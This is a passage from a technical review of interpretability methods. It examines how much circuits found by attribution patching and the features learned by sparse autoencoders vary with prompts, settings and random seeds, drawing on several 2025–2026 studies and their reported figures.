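An analyst has to make every choice before getting a circuit, and their effects can compound. For example, a different corrupted prompt changes the edge scores and therefore which edges pass the cutoff. Two studies from 2026 measured how much results change across many combinations of settings. Méloux and colleagues, in a paper for that year's International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), mainly compared the edges of the resulting circuits. Mahale, in August, compared the written claims that the circuits would support.

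### Edge scores from prompt to prompt

Méloux and colleagues studied GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. The tasks were IOI, greater-than and subject-verb agreement, where the model should follow "The worker" with a singular verb and "The workers" with a plural one. They scored edges with EAP and several of its variants.

For GPT-2 small on IOI and greater-than, they also measured the exact effect of ablating edges on individual prompts. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half its mean. For EAP estimates of the same effects, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

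The variation in the exact effects reflects real differences between prompts, since an edge may matter more on some sentences than on others. Averaging over prompts hides these differences. EAP's scores also contain approximation error. They were generally smaller and less spread out than the exact effects, but the mean fell proportionally more than the spread, so the scores varied more relative to their mean.

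An edge's average effect can be reliable even when the effect varies between prompts. Suppose an edge has a mean effect of 1. Its average over 100 prompts has a standard error of 0.05 if the standard deviation is 0.5, and 0.1 if the standard deviation is 1. Either is small enough to distinguish the edge from one with a mean of 0.5, but not from one with a mean of 0.95. A circuit therefore becomes unstable when many edges score close to the cutoff, or when the sample of prompts is small.

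### Circuits from resampled prompts

Méloux and colleagues tested how this affects whole circuits by keeping the settings fixed and changing the prompts in three ways. For bootstrap resampling, they drew prompts at random from the original data set, with repeats allowed, so a typical sample left out about a third of the originals. They also generated new data sets for the same task, and they paraphrased the prompts for every task except subject-verb agreement. Within each test, they calculated the Jaccard index for every pair of circuits.

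| Task and model | Bootstrap | New data sets | Paraphrased prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-than, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| IOI, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| IOI, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Subject-verb agreement, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
| Subject-verb agreement, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |
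| Subject-verb agreement, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |

The bootstrap mean is 0.561, which includes the perfect score in the last row, where the circuits have a single edge. Without that row, the mean falls to 0.50. Two circuits of equal size with an index of 0.50 share two-thirds of their edges.

The bootstrap gave the least stable circuits, even though it reused the same prompts. Across the five rows with all three tests, the means are 0.43 for the bootstrap, 0.75 for new data sets and 0.80 for paraphrases. Méloux and colleagues suggest that sampling noise affects individual edges, while the general mechanism is somewhat more robust to changes in wording.

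One problem with this explanation is that two fresh samples of prompts should differ about as much as two bootstrap samples of the same size, because both procedures mimic drawing from the same population. The circuits' error rates also differed between the two tests. Méloux and colleagues define a circuit's error as the share of prompts on which its prediction differs from the full model's. For IOI in Llama-3.2-1B, the error was 66% with the bootstrap and 15% with new data sets. Something other than the resampling procedure probably changed. The researchers used both a ready-made IOI data set and a sentence generator, so the tests may have differed in the kind or number of prompts.

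The bootstrap figures still show that a circuit can depend heavily on its sample, but they are weaker evidence of how sampling noise compares with the effect of rewording.

### Changing the settings

Méloux and colleagues next kept the prompts fixed and changed the settings. They compared four methods: ordinary EAP, a form of EAP-IG that moves the input from one prompt to the other, a form that moves the internal activations directly, and a method that uses gradients only at the clean and corrupted ends. They also changed how they combined scores and what replaced each activation. For each task, they computed a median circuit from all seven specifications and compared every circuit with it.

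The table shows the results for IOI in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The number of shared edges follows from the circuit sizes and the Jaccard index.

| Scoring method | Scores combined by | Replacement value | Edges | Error | Edges shared with median circuit | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | Sum | Corrupted prompt | 3 | 69% | 2 | 0.286 |
| EAP-IG, activations | Sum | Corrupted prompt | 12 | 69% | 2 | 0.125 |
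| EAP-IG, inputs | Median | Corrupted prompt | 6 | 69% | 6 | 1.000 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | Sum | Mean | 7 | 72% | 2 | 0.182 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | Sum | Mean at each position | 6 | 82% | 6 | 1.000 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | Sum | Corrupted prompt | 7 | 69% | 2 | 0.182 |
| Clean and corrupted ends only | Sum | Corrupted prompt | 9 | 69% | 1 | 0.071 |

An index of 0.071 here means that two circuits, of 6 and 9 edges, have one edge in common. With circuits this small, one more shared edge would raise the index to 0.154, so the low value can make the disagreement look more complete than it is.

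A more serious weakness is that every circuit in the table disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts, so none of them explains how the model does the task. An analyst who checked faithfulness would have rejected all seven, regardless of how much they overlapped.

The edges also seem to have made almost no difference to the output. The five circuits that took replacement values from the corrupted prompt have between 3 and 12 edges and overlap little, yet all five have an error of 69% and the same KL divergence from the full model to two significant figures. The error changed only when the replacement value did. The simplest explanation is that the replaced activations determined the output.

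The circuits that Méloux and colleagues found may be so small because of how the search worked. It started with the 30 edges that had the largest absolute scores and added more only until a path connected the input to the output, whether or not the circuit reproduced the model's behaviour. Removing edges that lead nowhere can then leave only a handful.

On greater-than, the same model's errors look better, at about 20% for most specifications. The lowest overlap with the median circuit was 0.086, for a circuit that took the median of the scores and replaced activations with values from the corrupted prompt. It had 10 edges and the median circuit had 28, so their overlap couldn't have exceeded 0.36. They shared only three edges, which is a large difference even given that limit. But all five circuits that used the corrupted prompt again had the same error and the same KL divergence, so the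 20% may also reflect the replaced activations rather than the edges.

Two circuits can have a low Jaccard index even when one contains the other, if their sizes differ greatly. For IOI in the base Llama model, one specification gave a circuit of 448 edges, while the median circuit had seven. Its index with the median circuit was 0.016, the lowest for that model and task. With circuits of these sizes, the index can be that high only if the larger circuit contains all seven edges of the smaller one.

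Results on IOI were steadier for GPT-2 small. EAP-IG on inputs found the same 20 edges with either the median or the sum, and with replacement values from either the mean or the corrupted prompt. Using a separate mean for each token position changed only a few edges. Applying EAP-IG to activations instead of inputs gave a five-edge circuit that shared one edge with the others. The errors were between 10% and 14%, and the five-edge circuit scored as well as the 20-edge ones, so a low error again didn't depend on having particular edges.

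These comparisons indicate that the scoring method can greatly change which edges an analyst reports, and that choosing a sum or a median sometimes makes no difference. They don't show that several faithful circuits for one behaviour have almost no edges in common, because most of the circuits either failed the task or did equally well without the edges in question.

### Stronger and weaker noise

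Méloux and colleagues also tested how circuits depend on the strength of a noisy corruption by adding noise to the token embeddings of GPT-2 small at nine amplitudes, from 0.01 to 5. As the amplitude rose, the circuits' errors and the overlap between circuits changed. The overlap varied most, relative to its mean, at an amplitude of about 0.2. One plausible reason is that noise of this strength hides the key words in some prompts but not others.

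Méloux and colleagues treat the noise amplitude as part of the experimental question, but stronger noise can also make the gradient estimates less accurate. Repeating the sweep with exact patching would separate the two effects.

### Edges that survive most settings

In another experiment, Méloux and colleagues varied several choices at once for the greater-than task in GPT-2 small: the resampling procedure, the way of combining scores, the replacement value, the EAP variant and the rule for choosing edges. No EAP variant consistently gave more stable circuits than the others.

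The edges selected across 330 circuits were far from random. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any circuit. Of these, 231 appeared in at least 10% of the circuits, 94 in at least 30%, and seven in more than 70%. The most common edge, from the layer 10 MLP to the output, appeared in 91.5%.

A paper that reports one of these circuits would therefore have strong evidence for a few edges, which may belong to the stable core that Méloux and colleagues suggest, but weak evidence for many others.

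A high selection frequency doesn't prove that an edge is important, though. All the specifications used related scoring methods, so an error shared by those methods would recur in every circuit. Edges that lead straight to the output may also be more likely to be selected in a search that works backwards from the output.

### A pre-registered grid

Mahale asked whether the differences between circuits would matter to someone who reads only the conclusion. The study used GPT-2 small on IOI and varied seven choices, including the output metric and the random seed. Mahale fixed the analysis plan and the grid of combinations in a timestamped record before starting the main runs, which rules out choosing them after seeing the results.

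A program then used fixed rules to turn each circuit into a structured statement of the kind a company might file under the EU AI Act. The statement covered the band of layers where the behaviour is located and the circuit's size class. Identical circuits always produced identical statements.

The main result is the flip rate, the chance that two specifications drawn at random lead to different claims. If N specifications produced a claim, and n_c of them produced claim c, then the rate is

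$$F = 1 - \sum_c \frac{n_c(n_c-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

Suppose 5 of 10 specifications lead to the claim "early layers", 3 to "late layers" and 2 to "middle layers". The 10 specifications form 45 pairs. The two claims agree in 10 + 3 + 1 = 14 pairs and differ in the other 31, so the flip rate is 31/45, or 69%.

Of Mahale's 15,840 specifications, 7,561 produced a claim. Among those 7,561, the flip rate was 73.2%, and the most common claim accounted for only 41.1%. One of the two most common claims placed the behaviour in early layers, and the other placed it in late layers.

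The output metric had the largest effect of the seven choices. When Mahale compared only specifications with the same metric, the flip rate fell to 59.4%, so agreeing on the metric would have removed about a fifth of the disagreement.

The flip rate depends on how the grid weights its specifications. The grid gives each specification equal weight, but analysts tend to copy the defaults of popular software. If nine out of ten analysts used the same settings, the conclusions of two randomly chosen analysts would differ much less often than those from two randomly chosen specifications.

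Mahale considers the measured rate a lower bound on the rate that all the field's defensible options would produce, because the software left out some of them, such as optimal ablation. This doesn't follow from the formula, because an extra option would lower the rate if most of its circuits gave the claim that is already most common.

### The effect of circuit size

Much of the 73.2% flip rate comes from differences in circuit size. A threshold rule determined how many edges each circuit had, and this number ranged from 10 to 10,000. Mahale calls size an outcome rather than one of the seven choices. Comparing only circuits of the same size lowers the flip rate to 27.5%, a much larger drop than fixing the metric produces.

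In about four-fifths of all pairs, the two circuits differ in size. The two rates are consistent only if the claim flipped in about 85% of these pairs. Since the claim includes a size class, many of these flips may reflect only a difference in size. A change from early to late layers would probably worry a regulator more.

Mahale also made random circuits of the same sizes and put them through the same program. With size held fixed, their flip rate was 42.3%, so circuits from the actual methods agreed more often than circuits of random edges. The results for each size complicate this comparison:

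| Edges in circuit | Specifications | Flip rate, discovered circuits | Flip rate, random circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 45.4% | 73.3% |
| 20 | 489 | 33.8% | 66.2% |
| 50 | 519 | 46.4% | 73.1% |
| 100 | 242 | 57.9% | 65.8% |
| 200 | 199 | 51.2% | 63.7% |
| 500 | 236 | 42.6% | 14.2% |
| 1,000 | 380 | 51.3% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 312 | 57.1% | 0% |
| 5,000 | 625 | 0% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0% | 0% |

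The average flip rate of 27.5% describes none of these groups well. Each pair counts equally, and almost nine-tenths of the same-size pairs are in the groups with 10 and 10,000 edges. The average therefore mostly combines a 45% flip rate for 10-edge circuits with a 0% rate for 10,000-edge circuits.

We can learn little about a good circuit from the largest and smallest ones. With 10,000 edges, almost a third of the model's total, even randomly chosen edges always lead to the same claim, so the perfect agreement comes from the way the program converts circuits into claims. Mahale reports that accuracy rose with circuit size from 51% to 95%, while guessing between the two names would give 50%. A third of the circuits that produced a claim had only 10 edges and probably couldn't do the task.

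The strongest evidence of instability comes from circuits with 500 to 2,000 edges. A large random sample has nearly the same spread across layers every time, so random circuits of this size rarely or never disagreed, but circuits from the actual methods disagreed in 43% to 57% of pairs. The methods must have favoured particular layers, with the settings determining which ones. Only 928 specifications fall in this range, about an eighth of those that produced a claim.

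Circuit size also affects Mahale's overlap figure, a median Jaccard index of 0.04. A circuit of 10 edges and one of 500 can't have an index above 0.02, even if the larger contains the smaller. Based on the counts in the table, nearly half of all pairs were so unequal in size that their index couldn't exceed 0.04. The low median is therefore weak evidence that the methods selected different edges.

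Mahale discloses most of this. The study reports results for each size alongside the overall results and warns that size distorted both the flip rate and the direction of the comparison with random circuits. It recommends caution for any multiverse analysis whose specifications produce objects of different sizes.

### Missing specifications and other models

More than half of the specifications (52.3%) produced no claim. The losses were uneven, so some metrics are better represented than others among the specifications that remain. One of the software's seven objectives for finding circuits didn't run at all on the software's own standard task. Mahale had set in advance the rule for discarding specifications and didn't repair any that failed.

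Discarding failures is reasonable, because an analyst who gets no circuit has nothing to report. But the flip rate then measures the chance that two analysts who both obtained a claim disagree, with extra weight on the metrics that failed least. Among analysts who make small repairs to failed specifications, the rate could be lower if the repaired specifications agree with one another, or higher if they produce further kinds of claim.

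The 95% confidence interval for the flip rate runs from 72.5% to 73.8%. This narrow interval reflects only uncertainty about the specifications on the grid, not about other models or tasks, since the study used one of each. Mahale expects this limitation to be the most likely to change the rate, because larger models have more layers and edges where results can differ, but doesn't clearly predict whether the rate would rise or fall.

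Mahale has pre-registered a replication on Pythia-160M, a model from a different family that can also do IOI. The replication uses a smaller grid with three seeds instead of five, and Mahale has specified which results would count as a replication and which as a refutation. No results appear to have come out by early December 2026.

### Noise, error and changed questions

Two analysts can get different circuits because of sampling noise, approximation error or differences in the question they are asking. More prompts reduce sampling noise and a more accurate calculation reduces approximation error, but neither removes disagreement that comes from asking different questions.

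Bootstrap resampling isolates sampling noise best because the model, the settings and the source of the prompts stay the same. Méloux and colleagues can therefore attribute the differences between their bootstrap circuits to the sample. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) ran a similar test on IOI, changing only the names in the sentences. The names shouldn't matter to the task, but EAP was still sensitive to them. Mahale's grid isolates this kind of noise only where specifications differ only in their seed.

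Approximation error is harder to separate. Méloux and colleagues measured exact effects and found that EAP adds relative variation at the level of single edges. They didn't build a matching set of circuits from exact scores, so we can't tell from their comparison how much of the 0.561 would remain without the approximation. The computation needed for exact measurements also limited them to two tasks on GPT-2 small.

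*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* answers part of this question with a new scoring method, CEAP. EAP-IG multiplies an edge's total change in activation by the average gradient along the path between the two prompts. CEAP splits the path into steps and multiplies the gradient at each step by the change in activation during that step. Suppose an activation rises by 3 in the first of two steps and by 1 in the second, and the gradients are 2 and 0. EAP-IG multiplies the total change of 4 by the average gradient of 1 and gives 4. CEAP gives 3 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 6, which is how much this activation changed the output.

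The researchers drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and compared the circuits from each, for three tasks on GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. CEAP's circuits overlapped across samples at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more, while reproducing the model's behaviour about as well. Both methods used the same prompts and metric, so the extra stability came from the scores. Some of the apparent sampling noise is therefore avoidable, because a poor estimate can make an edge's average more sensitive to the prompts in the sample.

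Exact interventions can also give unstable circuits. ACDC, an automated search that removes edges one at a time without using gradients, works backwards through the layers but doesn't specify the order of the heads within a layer. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* varied only this order, which is unrelated to any question about the model, and found substantially different circuits at the same threshold. This is probably because ACDC's early decisions affect its later ones.

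Neither of the two main studies separates the effect of asking a different question from the effect of measuring less accurately. When Méloux and colleagues switch the replacement value from the corrupted prompt to the mean, they change both the comparison and the size of the approximation error. Holding the metric fixed in Mahale's grid shows how strongly the metric affects the claim, but not whether two metrics measure different effects well or measure the same effect, one of them badly.

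Rewording a prompt can also unintentionally change the question. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* found circuits for individual sentences that test subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small. The sentence templates fell into two groups, with substantial overlap between circuits in the same group but almost no shared edges between circuits from different groups. The templates also differ in which noun governs the next verb, and therefore in which noun the corrupted prompt changes. It is the first noun in "The books from the authors" and the second in "The books that the authors". If the relevant information starts at a different word, it is unsurprising that the circuits use different edges.

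By contrast, Méloux and colleagues found an overlap of about 0.80 after paraphrasing. They used other tasks and averaged scores over whole data sets. If each data set contained a similar mixture of wordings, the averages could agree even when the model used different edges for each wording.

Changing the metric or the corrupted prompt can change the question that a circuit analysis answers. To isolate that effect for whole circuits, an analyst would have to change only the metric or the corrupted prompt, while using exact patching, enough prompts to make sampling noise negligible, and circuits of one size that all perform the task. Zhang and Nanda came closest by patching heads exactly and changing one setting at a time, but they scored heads individually and didn't assemble them into circuits.

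## Comparison with random seeds and settings in trained tools

Unlike integrated gradients and patching, trained interpretability tools can give different results when the analyst retrains them and changes only the random seed. Researchers have documented this best for sparse autoencoders. If the choice of a baseline or output metric changes conclusions as much as a new seed does, then avoiding training improves reliability less than it seems to.

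### Training a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites a model's activation h as a sum of a few learned features. It has an encoder and a decoder:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder gives every feature a coefficient, and the function σ sets most of these to zero. The decoder stores one direction for each feature and reconstructs the activation by summing the directions, weighted by their coefficients. An SAE for GPT-2 small might have 16,384 features for an activation of 768 numbers, with 64 features active on each token.

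Training adjusts the weights W and the biases b to reduce

$$\|h-\hat h\|^2 + \alpha\,L_{\text{reg}}(z)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises the SAE for using many features, and α sets the strength of the penalty. In the older ReLU design, the penalty is the sum of the coefficients. A TopK SAE instead keeps the k largest coefficients and sets the rest to zero, so it doesn't need a penalty.

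The seed sets the SAE's random starting weights and can also set the order of the training data. The data contain no list of correct features, so training with a different seed may produce different features that reconstruct the activations about equally well.

Feature 12 in one run has no special relation to feature 12 in another, so comparing two runs requires matching their features first. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired the features one to one with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They did this once with the encoder weights and once with the decoder weights. A feature counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time. A cosine of 0.7 is an angle of about 46 degrees, so shared features can still point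 in noticeably different directions.

### How many features return

Paulo and Belrose kept the data and their order fixed and changed only the starting weights. For SAEs with about 131,000 features, trained on a feedforward (MLP) layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared between two seeds. For SAEs with about 33,000 features on Pythia-160M, the share was 42%. The share of unmatched features fell slowly as more SAEs were trained on Pythia. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in a typical one still had no match in any of the others.

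Some of the unmatched features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and the closest feature in the other run responded to something unrelated. A clear description of a feature therefore doesn't show that another run would find it.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, again changing only the starting weights. On average, a feature reappeared in another run about 75% of the time, but the rate varied widely between features. About 52% were stable, meaning that they reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%.

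The 75% and 30% figures can both be right. Gerasimov and colleagues used a smaller model, a different kind of activation and an eighth as many features. Their matching rule was also looser, since it compared only decoder directions and let several features share a partner. Allowing shared partners made little difference, because the Hungarian algorithm, which requires one-to-one matches, gave almost the same set of matched features.

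They then tested how much the unstable features matter by deleting features from the reconstruction. Unstable features are active on 0.18% of tokens on average and stable ones on 0.44%, so the researchers deleted four unstable features for every stable one. Deleting the unstable features still barely changed the reconstruction or GPT-2's next-token predictions, while deleting the stable ones did much more damage. These results are averages over ordinary text, so a rare feature could still matter a great deal on the few prompts an analyst chooses to study.

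The directions of the unstable features were also concentrated in a part of the activation space that was similar from seed to seed. Gerasimov and colleagues think that SAEs often describe the same part of the space with different sets of directions, much as two people can describe the same flat sheet of paper with different pairs of axes. They reproduced the effect with artificial data in which some of the true features lay in a shared plane. The SAEs recovered the plane but not the individual features. They acknowledge that this shows the mechanism can cause instability, but not that it causes every case in a real model.

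### Settings change the effect of the seed

Anyone who trains an SAE also chooses its type, its size and the number of active features. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several types on the same layer of GPT-2, all with 16,384 features. JumpReLU, in the last row, learns a separate activation threshold for each feature.

| SAE type | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
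|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

Raising k from 32 to 80 in a TopK SAE improves the reconstruction but more than doubles the share of unstable features. The ReLU SAE has almost no unstable features but reconstructs the activations less well. Paulo and Belrose also found ReLU SAEs more stable than TopK ones, though Song and colleagues reported the opposite in 2025. One suggested explanation is that the studies' SAEs had different numbers of dead features, which never activate.

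The evidence on how SAE size affects overlap between seeds is mixed. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in larger SAEs. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports that 91.8% of features matched across seeds in SAEs with 512 features, 87.0% with 4,096 and 54.5% with 32,768, but k also doubled at the largest size. Gerasimov and colleagues found that going from 16,384 to 65,536 features cut the unstable share from 21.9% to 8.8% in layer 4 of GPT-2 but raised it from 6.2% to 46.8% in layer 7 of Pythia-160M. Longer training lowered the unstable share at first, but in their main setting it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

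How similar two SAEs appear also depends on the measure. *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers* (2025) compared SAEs of different sizes and found an average similarity of about 0.90 between a feature and its best match, but only 55–65% of features passed a strict test for recovery.

### Attempts to make features stable

Fel and colleagues (2025) proposed archetypal SAEs, which build each feature direction as a weighted average of representative data points, and reported that the resulting features were more stable. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, traced this gain to the starting weights. All the archetypal runs began with the same decoder, made from the centres of clusters in the data, so the distance between any two runs was zero before training.

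To check this, Brzozowski and Chung gave an ordinary TopK SAE the same starting decoder. They measured the distance between two trained runs on Pythia-160M, where 0 means identical features. It was 0.200 for ordinary SAEs with random starts, 0.170 for archetypal SAEs and 0.112 for ordinary SAEs with the shared start. When they gave the archetypal SAEs random starts, the runs were about 0.35 apart by a similar measure after 50 million tokens, compared with 0.17 for ordinary SAEs. The archetypal design itself therefore slowed the runs' convergence in this test, although they tried only one set of training settings.

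An SAE uses a feature's encoder weights to detect it and its decoder direction to write it back, and ordinary training lets the two diverge. To make features more consistent across runs, Brzozowski and Chung force the inner product of the two to equal one for every feature (*Aligned Training*, 2026). In Gemma 2 2B, this brought the features of different runs closer together throughout training and improved reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues instead pooled features from several runs, removed near-duplicates, and started a new SAE from those that reappeared most often. After brief further training, this SAE reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary one and had fewer unstable features, but the method requires training several SAEs first.

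Some trained tools depend less on their seed. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) finds circuits by learning a mask that keeps or removes each part of a model. On IOI in Llama-3.2-1B, five seeds gave highly consistent masks. Unlike an SAE, which constructs its own features, a mask only selects among existing heads and neurons.

### Why 30% and 0.56 are not comparable

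It is tempting to set the 30% of shared features beside the mean Jaccard index of 0.56 that Méloux and colleagues found for circuits from resampled prompts, and to conclude that circuits are the more stable of the two. The two numbers use different formulas, but that is easy to fix. If two equally large sets share a fraction s of their members, their Jaccard index is

$$J = \frac{s}{2-s}$$

A 30% match therefore corresponds to an index of 0.18, and an index of 0.56 means that two circuits of equal size share about 72% of their edges. Several other differences remain.

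The first is what counts as the same item. An edge between two attention heads has a fixed identity, so it is either in both circuits or it isn't. Features match by degree, so a stricter cosine threshold lowers the share that counts as matching. A similar rule for circuits might match edges from different heads that perform the same function, which would raise the overlap.

Chance levels also differ. Random circuits of a few hundred edges in GPT-2 small have an index close to zero. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software package for finding circuits, reports indices of 0.80 to 0.92 across seeds. These can't be compared directly with 0.56, because its circuits keep 70% of a model's heads and MLPs, and two random selections of that size would score about 0.54. Dividing the index by its chance level doesn't solve the problem, because circuits that overlap less can then score higher. In *Circuit Condensation*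 (2026), which retrains a model to concentrate a behaviour in fewer edges, the median index across seeds was 0.53 on IOI, or 205 times the chance level, and 0.76 on docstrings, or 45 times the chance level.

The chance that two features match by luck depends on the geometry of the activations. Two random directions in a space of 768 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.04 of zero, so a match at 0.7 would almost never happen by luck. But real activations often lie far from the origin, which makes directions look alike. Brzozowski and Chung found an average cosine of 0.36 between cluster centres in Pythia-160M before they subtracted the mean activation, and almost zero afterwards. Gerasimov and colleagues used a better control, training SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Few features were stable there, so the matches in the trained model reflect something GPT-2 had learned.

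The experiments also changed different things. Paulo and Belrose held the data fixed and changed the starting weights, while Méloux and colleagues resampled the prompts and had no starting weights to change. An SAE is meant to describe everything in a layer on all kinds of text, whereas a circuit covers only the strongest edges for one task. The models had 8 billion parameters in the first experiment and about 1 billion or fewer in the second. The two results show that both kinds of tool can give unstable lists, but they don't show which kind is less stable.

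### Comparisons within one study

Mahale's grid is the closest to a direct comparison because it varied a seed and several analytic choices on one model and task. The flip rate, the chance that two specifications lead to different written claims, was 0.7316. Comparing only specifications with the same seed lowered it by 0.0009, while comparing only those with the same output metric lowered it by 0.1377, about 150 times as much. Matching on any one of the other choices lowered it by 0.008 to 0.031.

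This seed only selected which prompts to sample from the templates. Nothing was trained, and Mahale warns against reading the result as evidence about random training. In this grid, agreeing on a metric helped far more than agreeing on a sample of prompts.

Changing the seed alone can flip the claim even when fixing the seed doesn't lower the flip rate. Suppose the seed and the metric each have two options, and the analyst reaches one claim when the option numbers match (1-1 or 2-2) and another when they don't. Two analysts who choose at random disagree half of the time, and they still disagree half of the time if they use the same seed. Yet changing the seed while keeping the metric fixed always flips the claim. To rule this out, an analyst would have to compare specifications that differ only in their seed.

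*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) separates the effect of a setting from that of the seed. The researchers trained four variants of one sparse autoencoder design with three seeds each and scored nine snapshots from every training run. One benchmark tests how well deleting features removes an unwanted correlation from a classifier. In a standard version of this benchmark, the choice of variant accounted for only 9% of the variance in scores. Most of the rest came from the seed and from fluctuations between snapshots.

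An analyst can also keep the SAEs fixed and vary only how they are judged. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) studied a common procedure in which one language model describes a feature from example texts and another tests the description. They varied the source of the texts, the random draw of examples, the model that wrote the description and its wording. For all four scores and both models they tested, these choices together accounted for more of the variance than the type of SAE did. For one score on Pythia-160M, the draw of examples alone accounted for more than half of the variance, and the type of SAE for less than 7%.

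So an analyst's choices or a seed can outweigh an important training setting. Neither study varied both the SAE's seed and the analyst's choices in the same experiment. A feature's score may also legitimately differ between texts, since a feature that responds to computer code should score badly on Wikipedia. Van der Ben and colleagues point out that this can't easily explain the poor agreement they found between two collections of general web text.

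### Retraining and rerunning

Checking a new seed takes much more compute than checking a new baseline. Gerasimov and colleagues trained each of their SAEs on a billion token activations, and Paulo and Belrose used 8 billion tokens for each of their Pythia-160M SAEs. With attribution patching, trying another corrupted prompt takes only a few passes through the model.

Someone who downloads a public SAE usually can't tell how much its seed mattered. Li (2026) had to train new SAEs for *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* because no public release included a second seed. In some public collections, the effect of the seed is even harder to see. The developers of Gemma Scope, a set of SAEs for Gemma 2, told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in it had started from the same seed, which probably helped other researchers match features between its layers.

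Training-free methods have the advantage that analytic choices are easy to check, but this also makes it easy to try many specifications and publish only one. Once the results are in, seeds are simpler to handle than analytic choices. Nobody has a scientific reason to prefer one seed to another, so it makes sense to average over them. Averaging over two output metrics, however, may combine the answers to two different questions.

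### Attribution over autoencoder features

Many researchers now combine the two kinds of tool by applying attribution methods to SAE features instead of heads or neurons. The result is an attribution graph, in which each link estimates how strongly a feature in one layer affects a feature in a later one. Li writes the matrix of links as

$$W = E\,J\,D$$

D holds the decoder directions of the earlier SAE, and E holds the encoder weights of the later one. J is the matrix of gradients for the part of the model between the two SAEs, computed on a particular prompt. The seeds and training settings determine E and D. The analyst chooses the prompt and makes a linear approximation when using J to predict what an intervention would do.

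The approximation has a weakness specific to TopK SAEs. Suppose k is 2 and three features have scores of 5, 3 and 2.9, so only the first two are active. An intervention then lowers the second score to 2.8. The usual graph predicts that the second feature's coefficient will fall from 3 to 2.8, but the third feature replaces it, so the second coefficient falls to 0 and the third rises from 0 to 2.9. When Li zeroed single features in five public pairs of SAEs, the set of active features in the next layer changed in 74% to 89% of cases.

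Li also measured the effect of the seed by training SAEs on two neighbouring layers of Pythia-70M with six different starts, then scoring how well one run's graph could reproduce another's, with 1 being perfect. Matching features one to one gave a score of 0.22 for the whole graph. Rewriting each feature as a combination of several features from the other run raised it to 0.57. For the links between features active in the first run, the score was 0.85 when the second run's graph kept all its features, but 0.47 when it kept only its active ones. Most of this loss came from features just below the cutoff for being active. Two runs with the same start but a different data order showed a similar loss.

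On the same SAEs, the usual graph's median error in predicting the effect of zeroing a feature was 84% of the true change. Adding the predicted changes first and then reselecting the k largest scores cut the error to 5%. These results show that the seed and the approximation both affect the same graph, but they can't show which has the larger effect, because the first test compares whole graphs and the second compares predictions for single interventions.

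The choice of output metric can change which approximation looks better. On subject-verb agreement, with a public pair of SAEs, Li put the predicted features back into the model and checked the logit difference. The predictions with the better feature coefficients had an average error of 0.285, compared with 0.146 for the usual graph and 0.237 for predicting no change. An analyst interested in the model's answer would therefore choose the usual graph, even though the other method better predicts which features switch on.

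Analysts make further choices after computing the links. *CIRCUS* (2026) shows that different pruning thresholds turn one graph into different circuits. Its graphs are built from transcoders, which are trained much like SAEs but imitate what a layer computes. The sample of prompts also affects which features end up in a circuit. *CircuitSteer* (2026) kept the SAEs for Gemma-2-2B fixed and drew new example prompts, and the resulting circuits had Jaccard indices of 0.58 to 0.77. But the average direction of each circuit's features stayed nearly the same, with cosines of 0.90 to 0.97.

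No published study appears to have measured training seeds and analytic choices together, on one model and task, with a common measure of how far the conclusion moves. Attribution over SAE features would allow it:

1. Choose a task that the model performs well, and train perhaps ten SAEs per layer that differ only in their seed.
2. For each seed, compute circuits with several corrupted prompts, replacement values and output metrics, all of the same size and all able to perform the task.
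3. Describe each circuit in terms that don't depend on the numbering of features, such as the layers it names or the change in output it predicts for a new intervention.
4. Compare pairs of circuits that differ only in the seed, pairs that differ only in one analytic choice, and pairs that differ in both.

Resampling the prompts would also show how much of the disagreement is sampling noise, and patching some features exactly would show how much is approximation error. The third step is the hardest to get right, since a description that is too coarse could hide real differences, while with one that is too fine, two names for the same direction could count as a disagreement.

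## Whether different circuits mean different mechanisms

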